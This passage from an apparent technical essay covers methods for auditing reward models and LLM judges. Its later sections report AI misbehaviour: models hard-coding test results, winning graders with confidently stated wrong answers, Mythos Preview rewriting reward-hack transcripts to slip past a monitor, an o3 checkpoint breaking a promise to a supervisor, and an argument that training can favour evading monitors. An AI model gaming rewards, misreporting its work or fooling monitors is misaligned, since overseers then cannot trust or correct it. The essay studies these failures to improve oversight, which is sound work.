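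Anthropic has since repeated the game with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of a language model, one to describe activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, auditors using the earlier tools succeeded by tracing the odd behavior to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI auditors with the new tool could succeed without that data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. So activations can partly make up for missing training data, but most attempts failed.

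The descriptions can also be false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved the tool's results on auditing tasks. They also found that longer training could worsen some of those results. Other researchers can continue this work because Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the audited model.

### Comparing tools with and without internals

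A single game with four teams can't rank auditing tools, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, for *AuditBench*. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals, by having a second language model write many varied prompts. Tools that did use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on average on models with stronger training against confessing.

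Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 with an autoencoder. A tool that wrote varied prefills raised this to 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features, and much stronger models are now available. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on deliberately implanted behaviors may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

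None of these comparisons audited a grader. For judges, the results suggest that auditors should try varied questions and prefills before asking for activations. Neither method works on ordinary reward models, which don't generate text. Without activations, auditors of those models have to rely on tests that use only scores, and nobody seems to have compared such tests with activations in the same way. Internals might therefore be more useful for auditing reward models than AuditBench suggests.

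### Unused information and wrong labels

If a probe works, the information is present in the activations, but the grader may not use it. The language model from which a reward model was trained already represented a lot of information unrelated to scoring, so it is useful to run the same probe on that language model. If the probe works equally well there, auditors have learned little from it about what the reward model learned from human choices.

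Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can read a property from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the property to reach its verdict. They found evidence for the first two but not the third. They also found that how early in the network a change could alter a judge's verdict didn't predict how much a probe improved on that verdict.

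Feature labels are another common source of error. Haldar and colleagues looked up public descriptions of the Gemma 3 features that tracked summary quality and found references to numbers and code rather than coherence or fluency. The features still predicted the experts' ratings, so either the descriptions were wrong or the features tracked quality indirectly.

Features are also hard to name when properties occur together. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the high-reward answers were also longer, so a feature that seemed to mark good reasoning might only have marked a complete solution. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes a similar point about answers that are both longer and more confident, and uses rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to find which feature tracks length.

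Probes can also fail on new material, as Goyal and colleagues' probes did on new kinds of lie. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites evidence that probes for truth carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on very different ones. *PAIR* (2026) found that in tasks with several steps, probes meant to detect correct steps instead tracked whether a step agreed with the model's earlier conclusions, so they discouraged the model from correcting its mistakes. *Calibrating LLM Judges* notes that further training of the grader can also make a probe out of date.

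Failing to find a feature isn't strong evidence that it is absent. Haldar and colleagues checked four layers of Gemma 3 for features that tracked coherence and found none at layer 16, three at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. An auditor who received activations only from layer 16 could have concluded that the judge didn't represent coherence. An agreement that grants access to activations should therefore name the layers and token positions it covers.

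If a feature looks suspicious, an auditor can go back to paired edits to test whether, for example, confident tone raises the score. To find out whether the feature itself is responsible, the auditor has to change it inside the network and see whether the score moves. Shi and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a feature related to refusing harmful requests. Multiplying its activation by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but only 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

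## What gradients and interventions add: worst cases and causes

Gradients and interventions help an auditor find out what caused a score. Gradients show how sensitive the score is to small changes. In an intervention, the auditor alters the network and scores the answer again. The table lists five questions about causes and effects, two of which an auditor can answer with scores alone.

| Question | Method | What the auditor needs |
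|---|---|---|
| Which words moved this score? | Attribution | Scores, though gradients make it cheaper |
| Which training comparisons taught the grader this preference? | Influence estimates | Gradients and the comparisons themselves |
| Does this part of the network cause the preference? | Removing or replacing activations | Interventions |
| Would a repaired fault return after more training? | Fine-tuning the grader | Interventions |
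| What would a model learn from this grader? | Training a small model against it | A great many scores |

### Which words moved the score

The simplest way to measure a word's contribution is to replace it with a blank and see how far the score falls. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's contribution this way. Their blank is the padding token, a filler that normally makes texts the same length. An answer with N tokens needs N extra scores, but a gradient can estimate all N contributions at once:

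contribution ≈ (gradient of the score) · (token's embedding − blank's embedding)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The table applies this to "I may be wrong, but I think it opened in 1869", which scored 0.5. The embeddings are invented and have only two numbers each.

| Word | Embedding minus blank | Gradient | Estimated contribution | Contribution found by replacing the word |
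|---|---|---|---|---|
| may | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, −1.5 | −1.12 | −0.9 |
| think | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, −0.9 | −0.40 | −0.6 |
| 1869 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.50 | +1.0 |

For "may", the estimate is 0.2 × 0.4 + (−1.5) × 0.8 = −1.12. The estimates correctly show that the hedging words lower the score and the date raises it, but their sizes are inaccurate because the gradient is the slope at the actual word, and the slope may change between that word and the blank.

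Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope at several points between the blank and the word. *GrAInS* (2025) found it more reliable than plain gradients, which can be unstable, but the method needs a backward pass for each point. The result also depends on the choice of blank. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models never learned to treat a padding token or a row of zeros as missing information. An auditor should therefore try more than one blank and check whether the same words stand out.

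For a judge, *Grad2Reward* (2026) takes the gradient of the verdict's log probability rather than of a score. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, this gradient treats the reasoning text as fixed, so it misses any effect a word had on the verdict by changing the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues tested their estimates by using them to divide a reward among the words of an answer during training. One model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 53.8. The comparison run used no extra reward model, so attribution may explain only part of the gain. They also got better results from the size of each word's contribution than from a version that used its sign. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method correctly identifies which words raise a score and which lower it.

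### What a gradient saves

Someone with scores alone could estimate a gradient by changing one number at a time. If e stands for all d numbers in the answer's embeddings, the slope for number j is roughly

[r(e with number j raised by h) − r(e)] / h

where h is a small amount. This takes one score for the original answer and one for each number, or d + 1 in total. The Skywork reward model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied represents each token with 4,096 numbers. A 20-token answer therefore has 81,920 numbers and would need 81,921 scores. With access to gradients, the auditor gets all 81,920 slopes from one forward pass, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which works back from it. An ordinary scoring interface wouldn't allow the slow method anyway, because it accepts text and not altered embeddings.

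Gradients save less computation for attribution, since replacing each token in turn takes only 21 scores for a 20-token answer. An auditor checking a few suspicious answers can do without them. But for 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, replacement would take about five million scores, while gradients would take 10,000 forward and backward passes.

The saving matters most in the search for worst cases, where, as Casper and colleagues argue, gradient-guided methods can find failures that sampling misses.

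### Which comparisons taught the preference

If a reward model favors a confident tone, the cause may be a small group of the human choices it learned from. An influence estimate predicts how the reward model's errors would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. The auditor first writes a set of test comparisons with the right answer marked, for example hedged correct answers preferred to confident wrong ones. In a model with a single weight, the formula is

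influence = −(test gradient) × (1 / curvature) × (comparison's gradient)

The test gradient measures how the error on the auditor's test set changes as the weight rises, and the comparison's gradient measures the same for the error on one training comparison. The curvature is how quickly the slope of the training error changes, and it determines how far the weight would move.

Suppose the weight is the reward for a confident tone, and raising it increases the test error, with a gradient of 0.4. In one training comparison, someone chose a confident wrong answer, so raising the weight reduces the error on that comparison, with a gradient of −0.6. If the curvature is 2, the influence is −0.4 × ½ × (−0.6) = 0.12. The positive value means that training on this comparison made the reward model do worse on the auditor's test. In a real network, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for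 every weight, and researchers have to approximate it.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on reward models built from Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Influence estimates identified the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

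They then used the length test on the original dataset, without flipping any labels, and had people review the results. The reviewers found 47 wrong labels among the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence, and 13 among 100 chosen at random. They also judged 38 of the 100 flagged labels correct, so an auditor should review the labels on such a list before deleting any.

Fifty test comparisons were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the test comparisons from another dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.620. Preparing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds.

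The theory behind influence estimates is weaker than these results suggest. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks. The formula can also miss the combined effect of many similar examples, so a bias that thousands of comparisons each support slightly may be hard to trace.

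Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the method on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether each version picked out those sentences. The high-ranking sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. Similarly, a comparison with a high influence on the tone test might share only a topic with the test answers.

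Different methods also rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They found moderate agreement among methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients, but little agreement between types, such as gradients and word overlap.

The auditor can narrow the search by looking first at comparisons between a confident answer and a hedged one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly proves that only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can teach a reward model to favor agreement. The proof assumes that the reward model can score every answer independently. In real networks, training on one answer also affects the scores of others, so other comparisons may contribute too.

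The best way to check influence estimates is to retrain the grader without the flagged comparisons, then compare it with a grader retrained with the same number of random comparisons removed instead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when someone changes the data. Retraining can take a lot of compute. The retraining check in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. A small reward model needs much less, and Min and colleagues trained theirs on a single GPU. They found that flipping a few of the flagged labels and retraining improved accuracy, though they measured this on the same kind of test comparisons they had used to find the labels.

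### Replacing an activation

To test whether the score depends on the activations that a probe reads, the auditor changes them and leaves everything else alone. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard method, which runs the network three times. For the wrong answer about the Suez Canal, the steps would be:

1. Score the hedged version and record its activations.
2. Score the plain version.
3. Score the plain version again, but replace the activations of one part of the network with those from the hedged version.

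The plain version scored 2.0 and the hedged one −0.5, a gap of 2.5 points. The table gives invented results for replacing the last token's activations in three parts of the network.

| Part replaced | AUROC of a probe for tone | Score of the plain version afterwards | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.0 | 0% |
| A | 0.97 | 1.9 | 4% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.0 | 80% |
| C | 0.60 | 1.5 | 20% |

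A probe can predict tone almost perfectly from part A, but replacing A barely changes the score. Part B accounts for most of the gap. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because the parts affect one another. A single pair of answers could be unusual, so the auditor should repeat the test on many questions.

The auditor can also run the test in reverse, by putting B's activations from the plain version into the hedged one. The first test shows whether the high score depends on B's usual activations, while the reverse test shows whether they are enough to raise a low score. Alternatively, the auditor can remove a part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs.

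Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show why such tests matter. They looked for neurons (single activations) that tracked an answer's length or style in two reward models, and fixed them at their median values. In the reward model FsfairX, this raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better from 77.93% to only 78.02%. Subtracting points for length instead raised it to 85.12%, but lowered accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better from 95.14% to 93.45%. Fixing the neurons therefore left most of the length bias in place, even though they were among those most strongly correlated with length.

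An auditor can also push activations in a chosen direction, such as the one that separates confident answers from less confident ones. Nadaf did this for six concepts in the Skywork reward model. Pushing toward confidence raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, but pushing toward hedging also raised it, by 0.71. The two directions probably share something else that raises the score, such as general quality. An auditor who tested only confidence could easily have mistaken the result for a bias toward confidence, so it helps to test the opposite concept too. In Zhang and colleagues' SARM, the auditor could instead change a feature's weight in the score.

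### When attribution and replacement disagree

Attribution can also divide a score among the network's parts instead of the words. Nadaf did this for Skywork and another open reward model, ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The final score is a sum, so Nadaf could calculate exactly how much each of the 64 parts added to it. He then replaced each part's activations and ranked the parts again by how much the score changed.

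The two rankings didn't match. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, one for each category, so the exact figures mean little. For one Skywork pair, the feed-forward part of the last layer added the most to the score, 5.60 points, but replacing it barely changed the score. Replacing the feed-forward part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

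Nadaf suggests that other parts can make up for the loss of a late part, but nothing later can repair damage to an early one. This doesn't fully explain the result for the last layer, since no layer comes after it to compensate. A simpler possibility is that the last layer adds about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its activations changes nothing.

The 30-point change is also suspiciously large, because the two answers in that category differed by only 6.4 points on average. The replacement may have damaged the network's processing instead of just transferring a preference from one answer to the other. Attribution clearly can't substitute for replacement here, but the replacement results may not be reliable either.

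Attribution is still useful for deciding what to test, because it took about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while replacing all 64 parts took about 30 minutes.

### Unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often put a network into states it wouldn't reach on its own. For example, the natural values of a layer with two activations might all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). An auditor who takes the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

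Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others switch on pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The score may then change as the auditor expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the grader scores ordinary answers. The risk grows with the size of the change. Shi's team multiplied a feature by five in their test of refusals, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments with multipliers of up to 15.

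Nadaf's software includes a partial safeguard. It measures how far the altered activations are from those the reward model produces on ordinary answers, and flags results when the distance is large. An auditor can also start with small changes, increase them gradually, and see whether the effect grows steadily.

### Backup pathways

Removing one part of a network may have little effect because another part does the same job. Suppose two parts can each supply the 2.5-point bonus for a confident tone. Removing either one might lower the score by only 0.2 points, but removing both would lower it by 2.5. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

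This happens in real language models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found three sycophancy-related attention heads (components of an attention layer) that could substitute for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in the small language model GPT-2. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

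Testing groups of parts takes longer. A network with 64 parts has 2,016 possible pairs, and at the speed of Nadaf's tests, trying them all on one pair of answers would take about 16 hours. The auditor would therefore need attribution or a first round of single removals to choose which pairs of parts to test.

Parts that appear to be backups may also have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four open language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of this main signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other units deeper in the network supported the verdict:

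support = own effect + γ × λ

For example, with an own effect of 0.5 and γ = −2, a unit's support is −1.5 in the normal network and 0.5 once the main signal is removed. The unit has only stopped opposing the signal, although the increase looks like compensation for its loss. Of the 81 units tested, 68 followed this rule, and 52 of those opposed the main signal.

Setting an activation to zero or to its average corresponds to a different λ for each input, so the auditor doesn't know how much of the signal is left. This may be one reason removal methods disagree. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), replacing 57 heads of a 70-billion-parameter model with their averages did not clearly affect sycophancy, but two other kinds of intervention did. If one removal has no effect, the auditor should try other strengths and methods before ruling out that part of the model.

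### Fine-tuning the grader

A developer may try to repair a grader by training it on a few hundred comparisons that favor hedged correct answers. The bonus for confidence then disappears from its scores, but the training may have only hidden it, as safety training can hide a language model's harmful abilities without removing them. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in graders, but an auditor can test for it.

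The auditor trains a copy of the repaired grader on a few comparisons that favor a confident tone. Almost any reward model would learn this preference from them, so the auditor needs a second one as a baseline, ideally built from the same language model but never trained on the biased data. The numbers below are invented.

| Extra comparisons | Bonus for confidence, repaired grader | Bonus for confidence, comparison grader |
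|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The repaired grader relearns the bonus much faster, which suggests that the fault was still there. The evidence would be even stronger if the bonus returned after training on comparisons unrelated to tone. This matters if the developer plans to keep updating the grader with new human choices.

For an unrepaired grader, the auditor can measure how many corrective comparisons it takes to remove the fault. The auditor can then check whether the repair also works on new subjects and other ways of expressing doubt, because the grader may have learned only about a particular phrase, such as "I may be wrong".

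The result depends on the training settings, so a fault that doesn't return in one run might return in another. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks finding good settings, and that auditors work faster with the developer's own code.

### Training a small model against the grader

The tests above examine the grader, but the auditor ultimately needs to know what a model learns from it. Nadaf leaves open whether editing a reward model to stop it from favoring long answers would also stop a model trained against it from writing them. The auditor can find out by training a small model and comparing its answers before and after.

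This requires many scores but no access to the grader's internals. A run with 500 steps, 256 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt uses 500 × 256 × 8 = 1,024,000 scores. An auditor can use fewer scores by having the grader score a fixed set of answers, then training the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. Shinoda and colleagues did this with five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, or roughly 300,000 scores per grader.

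The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo chose over its own, and the corrected rate adjusts for answer length.

| Grader | Accuracy on RewardBench | Corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 89.0% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
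| GRM with a length penalty | 89.1% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 89.7% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| INF, 70 billion parameters | 96.6% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 2,201 |

INF had by far the best benchmark accuracy but not the best corrected win rate. Training against any of the three reward models without a penalty made answers longer, and this also happened with a second trained model, Gemma 2 9B. The penalty for GRM made Llama's answers shorter than before training, which suggests the penalty was too strong. GRM's corrected win rate rose but its uncorrected win rate fell, so which grader looks best depends partly on the measure. The judge that produced the win rates also has biases.

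In the Suez Canal example, the auditor would measure accuracy and tone separately. Suppose the small model hedges 40% of its wrong answers before training and 5% afterwards, while its accuracy stays at 60%. Training would then have made it sound more confident without making it more accurate. The auditor should repeat the run with different random starts, since one run could drift toward a confident tone by chance.

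A small model may not learn what a large one would. It might never write the kind of answer that exploits a fault, so the grader would never reward it. It might also pick up a crude habit, such as padding its answers, because it can't improve their content. Finding a fault in a small run is therefore good reason to look for it in the developer's model, but a clean run is much weaker evidence of how a more capable model would behave. Running the test at two or three sizes would show whether the problem grows with model size, though the developer's model may still be far larger than any the auditor can afford to train.

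## Questions that need training records rather than the grader's internals

The rewards a model learns from depend on which answers the grader scored, what text the grader received, and what the training code did with the scores. Two training runs could use the same grader and differ in all of these, so the auditor needs code, logs and checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

### One reward model, three training runs

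Suppose three developers train against the reward model from the Suez Canal example. The first uses the raw scores. The second clips them to between −1 and 1 so extreme scores don't dominate training. The third adds 2 points when a verifier confirms the date.

| Answer | Raw score | Clipped | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain, wrong | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
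| Hedged, correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hedged, wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Group relative policy optimisation favors answers that score above the average. In the first run, it favors the confident wrong answer but not the hedged correct one. In the second run, the two confident answers get the same reward, so training does not favor the one with the right date over the other. In the third run, it favors the hedged correct answer but not the confident wrong one. The reward model's weights are identical in all three runs.

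The table below lists the records auditors could use to answer the main questions of this kind. An episode is one attempt at a task during training.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which grader scored which episodes? | A log with each episode's task, grader version and raw score |
| What text did the grader receive? | The exact input, saved after the training code assembled it |
| Did the code combine, clip or override scores? | The reward code and settings, with each score before and after |
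| Did the grader change during the run? | Every saved version of the grader, with the training step when it came into use |
| Did the trained model learn to please the grader? | Checkpoints of the trained model, and permission to train copies of them |

An auditor who also has the grader can check the logs by rescoring a sample of episodes. If the new scores match the logged ones up to step 4,000 and differ afterwards, the developer probably changed the grader or its input at that point. If the grader is a judge, its verdicts can vary from run to run, so the auditor would compare averages over many episodes.

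### When reward code can read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring text, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of its reward calculations. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are a kind of reward model. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

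An auditor could not find this fault in the reward model's weights, because the mistake was in the code that decided what text to pass to the model. Anyone who read an affected input in the saved records would see it. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode.

Even so, the error went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood, an AI safety research group, also describes an earlier error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. A small random sample from the whole run could easily miss such an error, so an auditor should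 sample each stage of training and each kind of task separately. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers reasoning exposed to grading pressure, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Reward code that had access to the reasoning may not have used it. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test of secret-keeping, the model completed a hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed to this increase, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

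An auditor with the affected episodes and the grader could score each episode twice, with and without the reasoning. If the scores never differ, the exposure had no effect on the rewards. If some differ, the auditor can see which kinds of reasoning raised the rewards.

### The confident wrong answer

Anthropic also monitors training episodes for reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. It tested a key component of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks and on several datasets known to cause broader misbehavior in models trained on them. The component reliably detected all the datasets, and it detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. The 90% is a share of the hacks tested, not of all hacked episodes in a real run. Three days after publication, Anthropic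 clarified that it had tested only this component, not the full monitoring system.

One of the hacks the monitor missed closely resembles the Suez Canal example: a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. The monitor also missed some cases where the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded. It classed an attempt to misuse a tool as mere inefficiency, and it did not flag another hack because the prompt had described the behavior as permissible.

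Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them harder to spot. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1–60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for counting as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

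Training records can help show whether a model has learned to exploit a weakness in its grader. Paired edits or a study of the grader's internals could show that the grader tends to accept confident wrong answers, but if two models were trained with that grader, only one might discover this. To find out, the auditor needs answers from different stages of the run, their scores, and a trusted answer key. Suppose the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers early in the run and 30% later, on similar questions and with no change to the grader. The model has then probably learned to make wrong answers convincing.

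The auditor should draw these answers at random, because a file of episodes the monitor flagged would leave out the cases the monitor tends to miss.

### Testing whether a model wants to please its grader

A model that exploits a weakness in its grader may have learned only that exploit, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Auditors can't detect it from the grader's weights. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can give the same answers and get the same scores.

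The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
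3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used single quotes.

If R is the share of answers with single quotes, the gap is

R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. Stating both preferences matters because a model given only the grader's preference might respond as if users shared it. The researchers also converted the shares to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), so that results near 0% or 100% could be compared with the rest.

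They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style and all six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This took 36 trained copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader than the earlier ones. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

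In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
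| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it much more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did make it keep its promise. This is still worrying, because its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

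Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's training rather than to the method. They also considered whether later o3 checkpoints learn the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend. But on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

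The o3 finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no such effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that auditors should test each training run separately.

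For this test, an auditor needs checkpoints of the trained model and permission to train copies of them, but no access to the grader. Because the preferences in the documents are invented, the test shows only how the model responds to its beliefs about the grader. The auditor still needs the training records to find out what the real grader rewarded.

### Showing that training didn't reward subversion

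Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for covert misbehavior, published *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* in October 2026. The paper lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. The first is that training did not incentivize subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. The others are that strong tests find no tendency toward subversion, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that subversive reasoning would be detected.

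A developer might try to support the first claim by showing that every violation its monitor caught received a penalty. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why this isn't enough. What matters is whether breaking the rules earns more on average than following them, including when the monitor misses the violation:

average reward for breaking the rules = (success rate × reward) − (detection rate × penalty)

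Suppose success earns 1 point, and the model succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time when it breaks them. The monitor catches 90% of violations and deducts 0.5 points for each. Following the rules earns 0.40 points on average, and breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so training would favor breaking the rules. A penalty of 0.6 would reverse this by lowering the average for breaking the rules to 0.36. But if the model learned to avoid the monitor and detection fell to 50%, that average would rise to 0.60. Baum argues that more training can improve such evasion and so make a model less safe.

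To check the claim, an auditor needs an estimate of how many violations the monitor misses. People could review a random sample of episodes it didn't flag, or the auditor could test the monitor on known violations, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also added training tasks that penalize behavior such as gaining unauthorized access but don't reward finishing the task, so that a hidden violation would earn nothing extra. An auditor could confirm this by reading the reward code.

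Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence that outsiders could examine.

| Evidence | What the outsider examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | How models saved during training behave in tests | Whether the same behavior occurred in training and earned a reward |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning data, training tasks, reward models, and episodes with their records | How the developer responded to problems during the run |
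| Process reviews | A log of each change to the run and what prompted it | How much of this adjustment is too much |

Inspecting the training data is the most direct way to check the claim about incentives, because auditors can see the episodes and their rewards. Auditors also need details such as whether the developer removes bad episodes or gives them low scores. The model learns nothing from a removed episode, while a low score steers it away from the behavior.

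Process reviews address indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. A developer might notice alarming reasoning and add examples of more acceptable reasoning to the training data. After enough repetitions, this becomes hard to distinguish from training directly on the reasoning, even if no grader ever saw the reasoning. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, and that scheming could emerge in a way that no examination of the training run would detect. The three kinds of evidence could therefore disprove the developer's claim more easily than prove it.

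### When the developer chooses the records

The developer supplies all these records and may also choose which ones the auditor sees. The 3/p rule applies only to random samples, so the auditor would learn little about the remaining episodes from 1,000 clean ones that the developer chose.

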